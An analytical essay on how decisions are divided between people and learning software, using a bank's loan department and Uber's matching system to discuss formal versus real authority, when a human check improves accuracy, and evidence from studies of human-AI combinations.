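# Delegating decisions to learning machines: how control shifts, and why the results have to be learned in the field

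## What changes hands when a machine is given a decision

Delegation means giving another party the task of making or carrying out a decision, with some right to do so. Organisations have always depended on it. Shareholders delegate to directors, directors to managers, and managers to clerks. In recent decades, many organisations have also begun delegating to software that learns from data. Lenders use such software to score applicants, employers to sift candidates, and ride-hailing companies to assign requests to drivers. Economists, management scholars, philosophers and information systems researchers, who study how organisations use computers, have all written about the consequences, often using different words for the same thing.

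A decision consists of several jobs, which people and machines can divide between them. When a woman applies to a bank for a car loan, the bank has to gather facts about her income, debts and past repayments. It then has to propose an answer, choose whether to follow the proposal, and act by paying out the money or sending a refusal. Some months later, when a few borrowers have stopped paying, it has to review whether it has been choosing well. A loan officer could do all of this without software, or software could gather the facts and propose an answer while the officer chooses. Software could also approve every loan under 5,000 euros itself and pass the rest to the officer, leaving the review to an auditor who reads a hundred files a month.

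Each of these arrangements is a configuration, meaning a particular division of the decision that sets who does each step, who may overrule whom, and who sees what. The last of these is easy to forget. Suppose two officers have the same job title and the same right of override (a person's rejection or change of a machine's decision or recommendation), but one reads the application before the software's score appears and the other starts from the score. The score has far more chance to influence the second officer.

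A learning machine is a system whose builders fit its behaviour to data, and can refit it when new data come in, instead of writing out each response. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, contrast machine learning with rule-based automation, where software follows explicit rules that people have given it. An example of such a rule is "Refuse anyone whose monthly debts exceed half of monthly income", which somebody at the bank wrote and can defend or repeal. A model fitted to 200,000 old loans contains no such sentence. Its builders chose the data, the method and the quantity to predict, and the fitting process determined how the model turns an application into a prediction. So the bank cannot find out what it has delegated by reading the instructions, and what it has delegated may change the next time somebody refits the model. Many working systems combine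 fixed rules with learned models. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) describes fixed logic that limits the search to available drivers, and learned predictions of travel time that influence which of them gets the offer.

The remaining term, agency, here means the capacity to shape what people and organisations do by affecting their decisions. It implies nothing about consciousness or moral responsibility, and many philosophers would object to using the word in such a minimal sense.

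### Signing a decision and settling it

Economists described the officer's position long before banks had learning machines. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their examples were all human: shareholders with limited control over their board, top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and a president who controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. In their account, the two kinds of authority separate because of differences in information. A superior can always reverse her subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too much, because without his information she would probably choose something worse.

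The model has a principal (she) and an agent (he) choosing among at least three projects that look identical at the start. By spending effort, the principal learns what each project would yield with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. Some projects are bad enough that neither party would choose one blind. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it; on average that gives her αB, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well his favourite serves her. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

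u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

with g(E) standing for what her own effort costs her.

The middle term matters for machines because it gives the probability, (1 − E)e, that the delegate's choice prevails. Suppose the loan officer looks into a file closely enough to form her own view in three cases out of ten, so E = 0.3, and the software has a sound basis for a recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, so e = 0.95. The officer signs every decision, but the software's recommendation determines about two thirds of them, since (1 − 0.3) × 0.95 = 0.665. Her own view determines 30 per cent, and in the remaining 3.5 per cent neither has a basis for deciding. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the officer's close readings are independent of the software's blind spots, which may not be true of real files, but the software's share stays between 65 and 70 per cent however the two overlap.

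Aghion and Tirole also work out the case in which the bank drops the signature and lets the software decide outright. The informed agent then gets his way whatever the principal knows, so the machine's share rises from 0.665 to 0.95. The difference, 0.285, is E × e, the probability that both parties are informed, and formal authority matters only in those cases. If everybody's effort stays fixed, the officer's right to say no can therefore affect fewer than three loans in ten. In practice it affects even fewer, because she would have agreed with the software on some of them anyway.

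Effort does not stay fixed, though. In the model the principal chooses how hard to look, and she stops where the gain from looking a little harder equals its cost:

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E)

The left side shrinks as e or α rises, so the officer checks less when her delegate is better informed or his aims are closer to hers. As a made-up example, suppose α is 0.8 and the marginal cost of checking rises in proportion to E, at a rate that would lead an officer with no software to look closely at 80 per cent of files. If she has software with a sound basis for deciding half of the time, she looks closely at 48 per cent of files and the software settles 26 per cent. If that half rises to 0.95 and nothing else changes, she looks closely at about 19 per cent and the software settles 77 per cent. Nobody has reassigned any rights, and she checks less because that is a sensible response to a better delegate,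 not because she has become lazy.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while formal authority stays with the superior. One is overload, because a superior with too many subordinates cannot inform herself about each. Another is urgency, because a short deadline leaves time for only a cursory look. Both strongly affect a person who supervises software, because the software can produce proposals much faster than anyone can read the files behind them.

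Not all of the delegation model carries over to machines, because much of it concerns incentives. A human agent works harder to inform himself when nobody can overrule him, which is one of the main reasons to delegate. A scoring model does not put in less effort when an officer keeps rejecting its output, but the team or vendor that builds it might, so the incentive argument applies to them instead. The gap that α measures also has a different source. With a human agent it comes from private interests such as perks, career or an easier life, whereas with a scoring model it comes from the difference between what its builders fitted it to predict, say default within twelve months, and what the bank wants, which may be profit over the life of the loan.

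The third difference, and the most awkward for the officer, is that many scoring models return a number for every applicant, even one who resembles nobody in the training data. The uninformed agent in the model prefers to admit ignorance and recommend doing nothing. If the officer cannot tell a well-founded score from an unfounded one, the machine decides all of the 70 per cent of files she does not study, and its output is worth least on the extra 3.5 per cent.

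The obvious way for an outsider to measure who controls a decision is to count overrides. Aghion and Tirole warn that this count needs a correction, because a subordinate who expects a refusal will not make the proposal. Similarly, a model fitted to the officers' past approvals will mostly propose what those officers would have approved. The override rate alone therefore cannot show whether the officers have stopped checking its proposals or the model reproduces their earlier judgement, since either could explain a low rate.

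### Metahuman systems

In the basic Aghion and Tirole model, each decision stands alone and nobody gets better at the job. Lyytinen, Nickerson and King (2021) focus on learning in *Metahuman systems = humans + machines that learn*. They define a metahuman system as a sociotechnical system (people and technology treated as one whole) in which machines that learn and human learning together create capabilities original to the system. They argue that these hybrids differ from human learning in scale, scope and speed by enough to change how organisations should be designed and what goals they can set.

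They say an organisation must perform four functions to run such a system properly: delegating, monitoring, cultivating and reflecting. The loan department gives an idea of what each would require.

Delegating a decision means assigning its steps and the rights that go with them. This assignment cannot be settled once, at the time of purchase, because the model changes whenever someone refits it. Somebody needs the authority both to assign steps to the software and to take them back.

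A bank monitoring its lending model learns whether the applicants it approved repay, but never whether those it refused would have repaid. The repayment figures therefore won't show if the model wrongly turns away a whole group of sound borrowers. To detect that error, the bank has to collect other evidence, for instance by approving a few borderline applicants at random and tracking whether they repay. As noted earlier, officers also check less as the software improves, so a bank that relies on individual officers' diligence for monitoring will get less of it each time it buys a better model.

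Cultivating means looking after how both the model and the officers learn. The model needs fresh, correctly labelled cases. A bank can easily pay for this data but forget that its officers also need enough practice at judging whole files to keep recognising bad recommendations.

Reflecting means questioning the aims and the arrangement. The bank would learn from monitoring that defaults have fallen to 2 per cent. When reflecting, it would ask whether it still wants a low default rate if it has reached that rate by lending only to people who hardly needed the money.

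The list is a research agenda, not a set of tested results. Lyytinen and colleagues attach new research questions to each function and expect the answers to come mainly from learning by doing, which means trying arrangements and changing them in response to what happens. Their proposal adds to the economics the idea that E and e change over time and affect each other. Officers learn from scores and models learn from officers' choices, so a bank that sets its configuration once determines only where E and e start.

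### Two ways of sorting the arrangements

Two other papers from 2021 offer a vocabulary for the handover itself. In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, Baird and Maruping object that their field has long studied the "use" of information systems as if software were a passive tool. They argue that some software, which they call "agentic", now initiates action and can take on tasks with ambiguous requirements and an uncertain best outcome. They therefore replace use with delegation, which can run in either direction. The officer can hand a file to the scoring model, and the system can hand an unusual file back. Their unit of analysis is the pair, whose members each have endowments, preferences and roles. Three mechanisms connect the two: appraisal (roughly, judging whether a handover makes sense), distribution (dividing up the tasks and rights) and coordination (keeping the joint work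 on course).

Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, look instead at organisational routines, which are repeated patterns of work such as processing a loan. They distinguish developing the protocol (working out how to handle cases) from selecting the action in a given case. Dividing these two jobs between people and technology gives four forms of what they call conjoined agency. The examples in the last column apply these forms to the bank.

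| Form | Who develops the protocol | Who selects the action | In the loan department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | A program works out the monthly repayment; the officer does everything else |
| Arresting | People | Technology | Managers write a debt limit; the payment system blocks any loan above it, whatever the officer thinks |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | A model fitted to old loans supplies the scoring rule; the officer approves or refuses |
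| Automating | Technology | Technology | The model supplies the rule, and the system pays out or refuses on its own |

The table shows a difference that a single scale from "less automated" to "more automated" would hide. Under the arresting form, people still do the thinking but lose their discretion. Under the augmenting form, they keep their discretion but give up much of the thinking. An officer might well prefer one form to the other, and so might an applicant with an unusual but good reason for her debts. Murray and colleagues also argue that the forms differ in how a routine changes at a given moment and in how it responds to feedback over time. A written debt limit presumably stays the same until somebody rewrites it, whereas a fitted rule can shift as its data change.

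Baird and Maruping's account handles movement between the parties better because it covers the file that comes back, which the four forms do not obviously do. Neither framework alone captures the difference between signing a decision and settling it. An officer who approves or refuses loans after seeing a score is formally working with an augmenting technology. But if she studies only one file in twenty, so that E = 0.05 while e stays at 0.95, the software settles 90 per cent of the loans. The department then has, for most purposes, an automating technology, even though the officer still signs the decisions.

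The forms can also follow one another, as Raisch and Krakowski argue against several popular business books that urged managers to choose augmentation (people working closely with machines on a task) over automation (machines taking the task over). In their example, experienced human resources managers at JP Morgan Chase worked with a learning system for a year to find predictors of how well job candidates would perform, and to discard those that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The rules produced through this augmentation made it possible for the bank to automate the assessment, so the managers' judgement still influences how the system ranks candidates. Raisch and Krakowski add that such close work makes it hard, perhaps impossible, to say afterwards how much of the resulting model came from the people and how much from the machine. This is a problem for any attempt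 to divide agency into percentages, including the (1 − E)e calculation.

### Do machines have agency?

Much of this literature assumes that machines can have intentions, take responsibility or think, which many philosophers deny. Murray and colleagues say technologies can exercise "intentionality" over protocols and actions. Baird and Maruping write of software that can assume responsibility. Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024), in *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, open their framework for dividing decision rights by stating that systems "can also think".

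On the standard philosophical account, an agent is something that has intentions and acts on them. A scoring model has no intentions towards the woman who wants a car. It also cannot accept responsibility in the sense that matters to her, because nobody can reprimand it, sue it or make it apologise. People who hold this view can also worry that "the software took over responsibility for small loans" may be a flattering way of saying that the bank has stopped holding anybody responsible for them.

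The rival view defines agency by effects. The French sociologist Bruno Latour counted as an agent anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. This view is useful for studying delegation because it concerns what happens, whereas the standard account concerns what an entity is capable of. The loan officer can reason, weigh values and notice that a case is unusual, which are all the capacities philosophers require of an agent. But by the two-hundredth file of the day, her tiredness may determine the outcome. Rules that require a human in the process because of what humans can do tend to assume that the human will use those capacities.

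The usual objection to the effects view is that it includes too much, since a jammed printer also affects whether a loan goes out. One reply is to count only differences in who gets a loan. With the same officer and applicants, a different scoring model would probably change who gets one, whereas a different printer would only get the same people their letters a day sooner. Some philosophers of technology go further and assign agency only to the combination of person and machine. The JP Morgan case gives them some support, but their position makes it impossible to ask how much influence has passed from the officers to the software, which the bank needs to know.

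Much of the disagreement seems to come from using one word for two questions. Intentions matter when asking who should answer for a decision, while effects matter when asking what shapes it. A machine can without contradiction hold most of the real authority over a bank's loans and bear none of the responsibility, though this may be uncomfortable for the person who signs the file.

### Uber: when the software does the delegating

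These ideas fit Uber less easily, because its software delegates work to people. In *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans*, Stelmaszak, Möhlmann and Sørensen (2025) studied Uber through patent data and interviews with drivers and passengers. They use the same three mechanisms as Baird and Maruping (appraisal, distribution and coordination), but apply them to many algorithms dealing with many people at once rather than to a single pair. They call this distributed delegation. Their main finding is that the algorithms depend heavily on human inputs to delegate anything, which they contrast with recent theories that credit algorithms with unprecedented autonomy.

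The company's own description of matching shows that the system would have nothing to distribute without people at each step. When a rider sends a request, the system checks which drivers are online nearby, how far away they are, what vehicle the rider asked for, and any special requirements such as an airport queue. It estimates travel times with a model that learned from what drivers and riders did on past trips. It then looks for matches that work well across all the trips under way, so a driver may receive a request from a rider who is not the nearest. The driver can accept the offer, decline it or let it lapse.

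The study's evidence is limited because patents describe what a company wants to protect, which may not be what it runs, and drivers and passengers see only their own part of the system. The finding itself seems sound, since Uber describes much the same dependence on drivers and passengers, but its implications are less clear. A human dispatcher at a taxi firm also needs passengers to ring and drivers to answer, and nobody concludes from this that the dispatcher has no agency. So the study is strong evidence that algorithms don't act independently of people, but it gives little reason to doubt that they shape what people do. If Uber's engineers changed the weight that the matching system gives to waiting time, drivers all over a city would end up on different streets. Patents and interviews can't show whether the system intends anything.

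Uber presents each trip request to drivers as "an opportunity—not an assignment". Drivers may decline any request without penalty or deactivation, and the company reports that they decline or ignore "a significant share", though it gives no figure. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, drivers have formal authority over acceptance. Uber has a reason to stress this, since whether drivers count as employees depends partly on how much control the company has over them. But *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a nine-month study of drivers' experiences, found that Uber had significant indirect control over how drivers did their jobs, and that asymmetries of information and power were fundamental to that control.

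The two accounts can be reconciled because a driver can have an unqualified right to refuse and very little basis for using it well. She sees one offer, which the software has selected from a set of possible matches that she never sees. More information raises her E without changing her formal rights. According to the company's 2026 account, drivers now see their earnings before they accept, and in most markets they also see the pick-up and drop-off locations. Many also keep a competitor's app open and compare offers, which Uber's terms permit. A configuration that leaves out who sees what would capture neither change.

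The same company divides other decisions differently. When a driver's GPS position jumps across the city in a way real driving could not produce, software may flag the account for possible fraud. An internal team then receives an explanation of what triggered the flag and decides whether to restrict the account, and the driver can submit evidence to contest this. As with the loan officer, how much the team really decides will depend on how many flags it has time to investigate.

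Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, described how drivers for Uber and its competitor Lyft responded when algorithms assigned and evaluated their work. Researchers now call workers' attempts to resist or bend such systems "algoactivism". Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, doubt that workers and platforms will keep influencing each other indefinitely. They argue that platforms keep adapting to workers' tactics, so workers may have less room to interpret the system in their own way, and therefore less agency. This could happen even if drivers keep the right to decline a trip.

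## Why the best division of a decision is hard to work out beforehand

When Uber changes its matching system, much of the result depends on how drivers respond, and its engineers cannot be sure what that response will be. A bank dividing its lending decisions between officers and software has the same difficulty and four others. There are many possible divisions, and a change at one step can alter the value of a change at another. The officers will work differently once the software arrives, the software will change whenever somebody refits or updates it, and applicants and rival banks will respond to the new arrangement. Each of these difficulties needs its own remedy.

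### Counting the options

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, distinguish four degrees of delegation. A person can do a task alone, lead with a machine's help, help while the machine leads, or leave the task to the machine. Suppose the bank can choose any of these for each of six steps in a loan decision: gathering the facts, checking them, proposing an answer, choosing, acting on the choice and reviewing the results. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 configurations. Trying each for four weeks, one after another, would take about 315 years.

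No bank would do this, of course. Some of the 4,096 are absurd and others may be illegal, and a bank with a hundred branches could try a hundred configurations at once and finish in a little over three years. (Each branch would then see only a few loans per trial, and four weeks is far too short to learn who defaults.)

The bank could also avoid most of the work if the steps were independent, so that a change at one step had the same effect whatever happened at the others. It could start from its present arrangement, try the three other settings at each step in turn, and combine the best setting for each step. This would take 1 + 6 × 3 = 19 trials, or 76 weeks. If the steps instead fell into three pairs, with each step affecting only its partner, the bank would still need only 1 + 3 × 15 = 46 trials, or about three and a half years. The number of possible arrangements therefore matters only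 to the extent that steps interact, and the bank would save a great deal of time by knowing which ones do.

### Changes that only work together

Two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the other, so they cannot be judged separately. Here is an invented example with two steps of the loan decision, in which scores out of 100 measure the quality of the department's decisions.

| | Officer proposes the answer | Software proposes the answer |
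|---|---|---|
| **Officer gathers the facts** | 80 | 77 |
| **Software gathers the facts** | 76 | 86 |

Such scores could arise from the way records pass between the two steps. Software that gathers the facts might produce a standardised record that leaves out details officers used to notice in the original documents, making their proposals worse. Software that makes the proposals might misread some of the records that officers type in by hand, each in their own style. If both steps were automated, the software making the proposals would receive records in the form it needs.

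If the two effects simply added up, automating both steps would give 80 − 4 − 3 = 73. The score of 86 is 13 points higher, and this difference is the interaction. A careful manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only the improvements would reject both, with good evidence each time, and stay at 80. To find the better arrangement, she would have to try two changes together, and with six steps and three alternative settings for each, there are 135 possible pairs.

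Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, studied this kind of search in a model of organisations whose attributes interact. In the landscape metaphor, each possible form of an organisation is a place, and the height of the ground there is its performance. Researchers usually build such landscapes with the NK model from evolutionary biology. N is the number of choices in a form, and K is the number of other choices on which each one's contribution depends. *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination* (2024) explains that simulated decision-makers look for better solutions close to their present one, and that the landscape becomes more rugged as K rises towards N − 1. It then has several local peaks, such as the 80 in the invented example, from which every small step leads down, and a searcher can get stuck on any of them.

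Each of the bank's 4,096 configurations has 18 neighbours that differ at one step. In the extreme case where all the scores were unrelated, each configuration would have a 1 in 19 chance of beating all its neighbours, so there would be about 216 local peaks. If the steps were fully independent, there would be only one. A real loan department presumably lies somewhere in between, but its managers cannot use the model to find out where.

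Levinthal found that when there are several peaks, an organisation's starting form has a lasting effect on what it becomes, because it influences which peak the organisation reaches. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) conclude that local adaptation leads to the closest peak, which may be very far from the best one. Two banks could therefore buy the same scoring model, both improve it, and end up with different arrangements because one began with experienced officers and the other with a call centre. In Levinthal's simulations, organisations with tightly coupled attributes also failed at high rates when the environment changed. Their survival was strongly associated with successful "reorientations", whereas loosely coupled organisations could adapt locally. This suggests that a bank whose steps interact strongly may sometimes have to change several at once, though the evidence comes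 only from simulated firms.

The count of 4,096 also leaves out the order in which people and machines work. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, simulated two agents making a series of yes-or-no choices, where the second inherits some of the first one's results. Their "human" agent gives more weight to recent outcomes, and their "AI" agent weights all remembered outcomes equally. The pair did best when the AI agent followed a high-performing human, because equal weighting preserves and extends a good start. It also extends a bad start, so after a poor human the pair did better with a second agent that ignored the past and chose at random. Sen and Jakkaraju stress that real AI systems do not work by equal averaging, so the result is weak evidence about any particular product. But it shows how the best order can depend on the quality of the person who goes first, an interaction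 between the configuration and the staff.

### When a human check helps

Many organisations have the machine propose and a person check, without searching much for alternatives. The check can do harm, even though it seems safe. The condition under which it helps is simple to derive.

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay. Let a be the machine's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the checker catches, and w the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overturns. Because there are only two answers, overturning a wrong one always gives the right one. The accuracy after checking is therefore

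a(1 − w) + (1 − a)d

and this is higher than a only if

(1 − a)d > aw

A person who checks a machine's decisions improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time. A checker who catches 60 per cent of its errors and overturns 2 per cent of its correct answers raises accuracy to 94.2 per cent. One who catches 15 per cent of the errors and overturns 5 per cent of the correct answers lowers it to 87.0 per cent. The second checker leaves 19 out of 20 correct answers alone, but the machine gives nine correct answers for every wrong one, so her mistaken overrides outnumber her catches by three to one.

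Dividing both sides gives d/w > a/(1 − a), so the standard rises with the machine's accuracy. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the checker has to be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The threshold is 19 times at 95 per cent accuracy and 99 times at 99 per cent. The first checker's ratio is 30, so if the bank bought a model that was right 97 per cent of the time and she went on checking as before, she would lower the accuracy slightly, to 96.9 per cent.

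If a checker follows her own opinion on every file, the final accuracy is her own and the machine makes no difference. To improve on a machine that is more accurate than she is, she has to recognise the files on which she is more likely than the machine to be right.

The condition gives every error equal weight, which may not suit a bank. If a loan that goes bad costs ten times as much as a good loan refused, catching one bad loan can justify several mistaken refusals. The bank can account for this by multiplying each side of the inequality by the cost of the errors on that side. The condition also leaves out the checker's salary and any value that applicants or the law place on having a person look at the case.

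### Checkers who change their behaviour

The bank cannot measure d and w once and calculate the best division from them, because both depend on how much attention a person pays, and delegation changes that. Over-reliance on automation, or accepting a machine's answers too readily, lowers d, while under-reliance, or rejecting them too readily, raises w. One person can do both, by accepting the machine's answer on most files with little scrutiny and using her overrides on the few that annoy her.

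Suppose the first checker's bank replaces its 90 per cent model with a 95 per cent one. With fewer errors to find, she relaxes and catches 30 per cent of them instead of 60. Accuracy after checking rises only from 94.2 to 94.6 per cent, so most of the five-point improvement is lost, and the model would do slightly better without her. If her catch rate fell to 20 per cent, the department would be slightly less accurate than before the upgrade. Somebody who tested the new model alone, or assumed her catch rate would stay the same, would predict neither result.

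Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analysed this response by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model. Their principal (the bank's management, say) relies on a machine instead of her own effort, and she decides whether the machine or a human employee has the final say. E is now the machine's chance of identifying her preferred project, and e is still the employee's chance of learning what the projects are worth, at a cost to him of g(e). His own favourite is worth b to him, and the principal's favourite is worth only βb, where β is above 0 and at most 1. He weighs effort against cost as the loan officer did, which gives

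(1 − E)b = g′(e) if the machine has the final say

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) if he has it

In the first case, his effort matters only when the machine has no answer, which happens with probability 1 − E. In the second, he can always use what he finds, but the machine's suggestion is an acceptable fallback, and the more acceptable it is, the less he loses by not looking. In both cases, his effort falls as E rises, even if he keeps full authority. Athey and her co-authors warn that people may "fall asleep at the wheel".

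If b = 1 and the cost function is g(e) = e²/2, his effort is 1 − E when the machine has authority. Raising the machine's reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 then cuts his effort from 0.5 to 0.1. If he has the final say and β is 0.8, his effort still falls, but by less, from 0.6 to 0.28.

Surprisingly, the principal may prefer a worse machine. Suppose the employee's favourite project gives her 90 per cent of what her own favourite would. With the same cost function, a machine with the final say leaves her worse off than no machine unless its reliability is above about 0.89. If the employee has the final say instead, the threshold is slightly higher, at 0.90. The thresholds are this high because the example assumes that the employee would always find the answer without a machine. If he would find it only 60 per cent of the time, the threshold with the machine having the final say falls to about 0.15.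 The theory therefore gives a bank good reason to measure how well its officers do unaided, but much less reason to avoid machines in general.

Athey and colleagues name two such arrangements. With "unreliable AI", the organisation deliberately keeps the machine less reliable than it could be, so that people stay alert. "Antagonistic AI" makes recommendations that employees particularly dislike, so that they work harder to find an alternative. Both help only if effort responds strongly to the machine's performance, and their model includes no data on whether it does. A bank would also have trouble explaining to a refused applicant that it had chosen a worse machine to keep its staff alert. It might get some of the same benefit by withholding the score until the officer has recorded her own view. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey drew the milder lesson that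 organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs.

### What the experiments found on average

The theory shows that a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how often this happens by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The comparisons use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

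On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines two opposite patterns. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so nearly all of this evidence concerns one kind of configuration. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That explanation fits the condition for a useful check.

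One experiment used the same design, interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73 per cent) for different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and people working with the AI reached 69 per cent. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the figures were 81 and 90 per cent. The combination did four points worse than the AI alone on the reviews, so people must have overturned at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers. It did 17 points better on the birds, which means people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. The division of work was the same in both tasks, so a manager who had tested it on birds would have been wrong to extend it to reviews.

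Combinations of people and AI showed a loss in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to show a gain in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, although researchers had given both a lot of attention. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and machines in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to tell whether this approach helps or hurts.

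These experiments used mostly older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The agreement between the two syntheses makes the main finding more believable.

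The two analyses agree less about what helps. In the newer data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work, and people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. The earlier synthesis found no significant effect of either. Vaccaro and colleagues call the new analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many other ways.

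A bank cannot choose its configuration from these averages. To use whichever of the human or the AI is better alone, it would first have to find out which is better with its own applicants, and some laws or safety concerns might still require both. The results also vary far more than chance would produce. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that features of the experiments interact, for example explanations with the type of AI, but even with over a hundred experiments they had too few studies to detect it, the same problem the manager had with her two steps.

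### Machines that change and outsiders who respond

Most experiments keep the model fixed, but a bank's model keeps changing through refits and vendor updates. An officer may have learned over two years that the model is too generous to seasonal workers, so she overrides it in those cases. If the next version corrects the fault, her overrides will replace right answers with wrong ones, and she will have no reason to look where the new errors are. The department could then become less accurate even though the new model is more accurate than the old one, at least until she learns where the new model goes wrong. A run of 19 four-week trials takes nearly a year and a half, and by the end the early results may describe a model that the bank no longer uses. Familiarity with the work is not enough to make up for this. Software developers, for example, have wrongly forecast how much AI tools would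 speed up their own programming.

The people outside the arrangement change too. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review work on such feedback and note that people can change the features an algorithm uses to classify them, which shifts the data and may prompt retraining. If borrowers discover that a low credit card balance improves their chances of getting a loan, some will pay off the card the week before they apply and run it up again afterwards. A low balance then predicts less than it did in the old loans. After the bank refits the model, borrowers find out what improves their chances under the new version, so the fourth and fifth difficulties reinforce each other.

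A small trial tends to miss this, because few borrowers will bother to learn how a model behaves when one branch is using it for a month. They respond when the whole bank adopts it. Rival firms also respond once they notice, as happened when competing petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing software. Han and colleagues think the dynamics of such loops are hard to anticipate and control, but hope that tools from evolutionary biology and statistical physics will help. For now, much of the modelling uses very simple artificial agents, and Han and colleagues say that current models struggle to capture features such as the variety of real people and systems.

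### What narrows the choice

A bank can still learn something about which arrangements will work before trying them. Engineers and psychologists have divided work between people and machines for decades, and they have several ways of ruling out bad arrangements in advance.

The oldest approach is function allocation, which divides tasks according to what people and machines each do best. Lubars and Tan trace it to Fitts in 1951. Konsynski and colleagues propose a recent version that divides tasks by type of reasoning. Machines would handle deduction, where the conclusion must follow from the premises, and to some extent induction, which finds patterns in data. People would keep abduction, which means forming hunches and plausible explanations. In a loan department, for example, software would check the debt limit and estimate the risk of default, and an officer would work out why an applicant's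 income had doubled.

Such a list can save many trials. Settling three of the bank's six steps cuts the number of configurations from 4,096 to 64, as does ruling out two of the four settings at every step. The 2026 finding that combinations do better when people and AI handle different parts of the work also gives the approach some support.

A list compares people and machines one step at a time, so in the invented example it would assign both steps to the officer and reach 80 when 86 was possible. A list also becomes outdated. Lubars and Tan chose creativity and social skill as two measures of difficulty because earlier researchers considered them harder for machines than for people, but in the 2026 synthesis, people alone and AI alone performed about equally well on creative tasks.

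Levels of automation rank the ways to divide a decision, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Parasuraman and colleagues developed the best-known version, which, according to Lubars and Tan, focuses mainly on performance criteria such as capability, reliability and cost. An organisation can move up one level, look at the results and go back if they are bad. This is a sensible way to limit damage, and it should work well when the steps of a decision are nearly independent. When the steps interact strongly, changing one thing at a time can leave the organisation stuck with a division that no single change improves, even if a better one exists.

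Another approach is to ask people what they want. In a 2019 survey, Lubars and Tan collected about a thousand responses from American online workers on 100 tasks, and none of the tasks had an average preference for full automation. Most respondents wanted a person to lead and a machine to assist, and their trust in the machine was the factor most closely related to how much they would delegate. Only about five people judged each task, and they often disagreed, so the survey can hardly settle how to divide any particular task. A bank may still be able to use it to anticipate resistance to an arrangement, but not to tell whether the arrangement works. The arrangement most people preferred closely resembles the one that, in the experiments, did worse than the better of person and machine alone.

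The most ambitious approach is to let a machine learn whom to put in charge. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, built a software manager for a simulated car that either a human or an autonomous driver could control. The manager steps in only when the car breaks a constraint, such as by getting too close to another vehicle, and then chooses who drives next. It learns by reinforcement, with rewards for good team performance and penalties for situations that force it to intervene. When one driver was clearly better, the manager learned to recognise this. When the two were more evenly matched, performance in some cases reached about 187 per cent of what the better driver achieved alone.

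The manager can change drivers as the traffic and weather change, which a fixed list cannot do. But Fuchs and colleagues assume that both drivers have already learned their tasks, and the manager does not guide their learning. The method therefore doesn't account for a human driver who gradually stops watching the road because the manager so rarely calls on her. The gap is common in this field. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with autonomous software or robots and found that existing frameworks usually treat the team as a "predefined, static configuration". They found little research on how such teams form or how they improve over the long term.

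The software manager also needs experience before it can choose well. In a simulator it can crash any number of cars while it learns, but a bank that trained one on real loan applications would be experimenting on its borrowers.

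## Image classification experiments: who should pass work to whom

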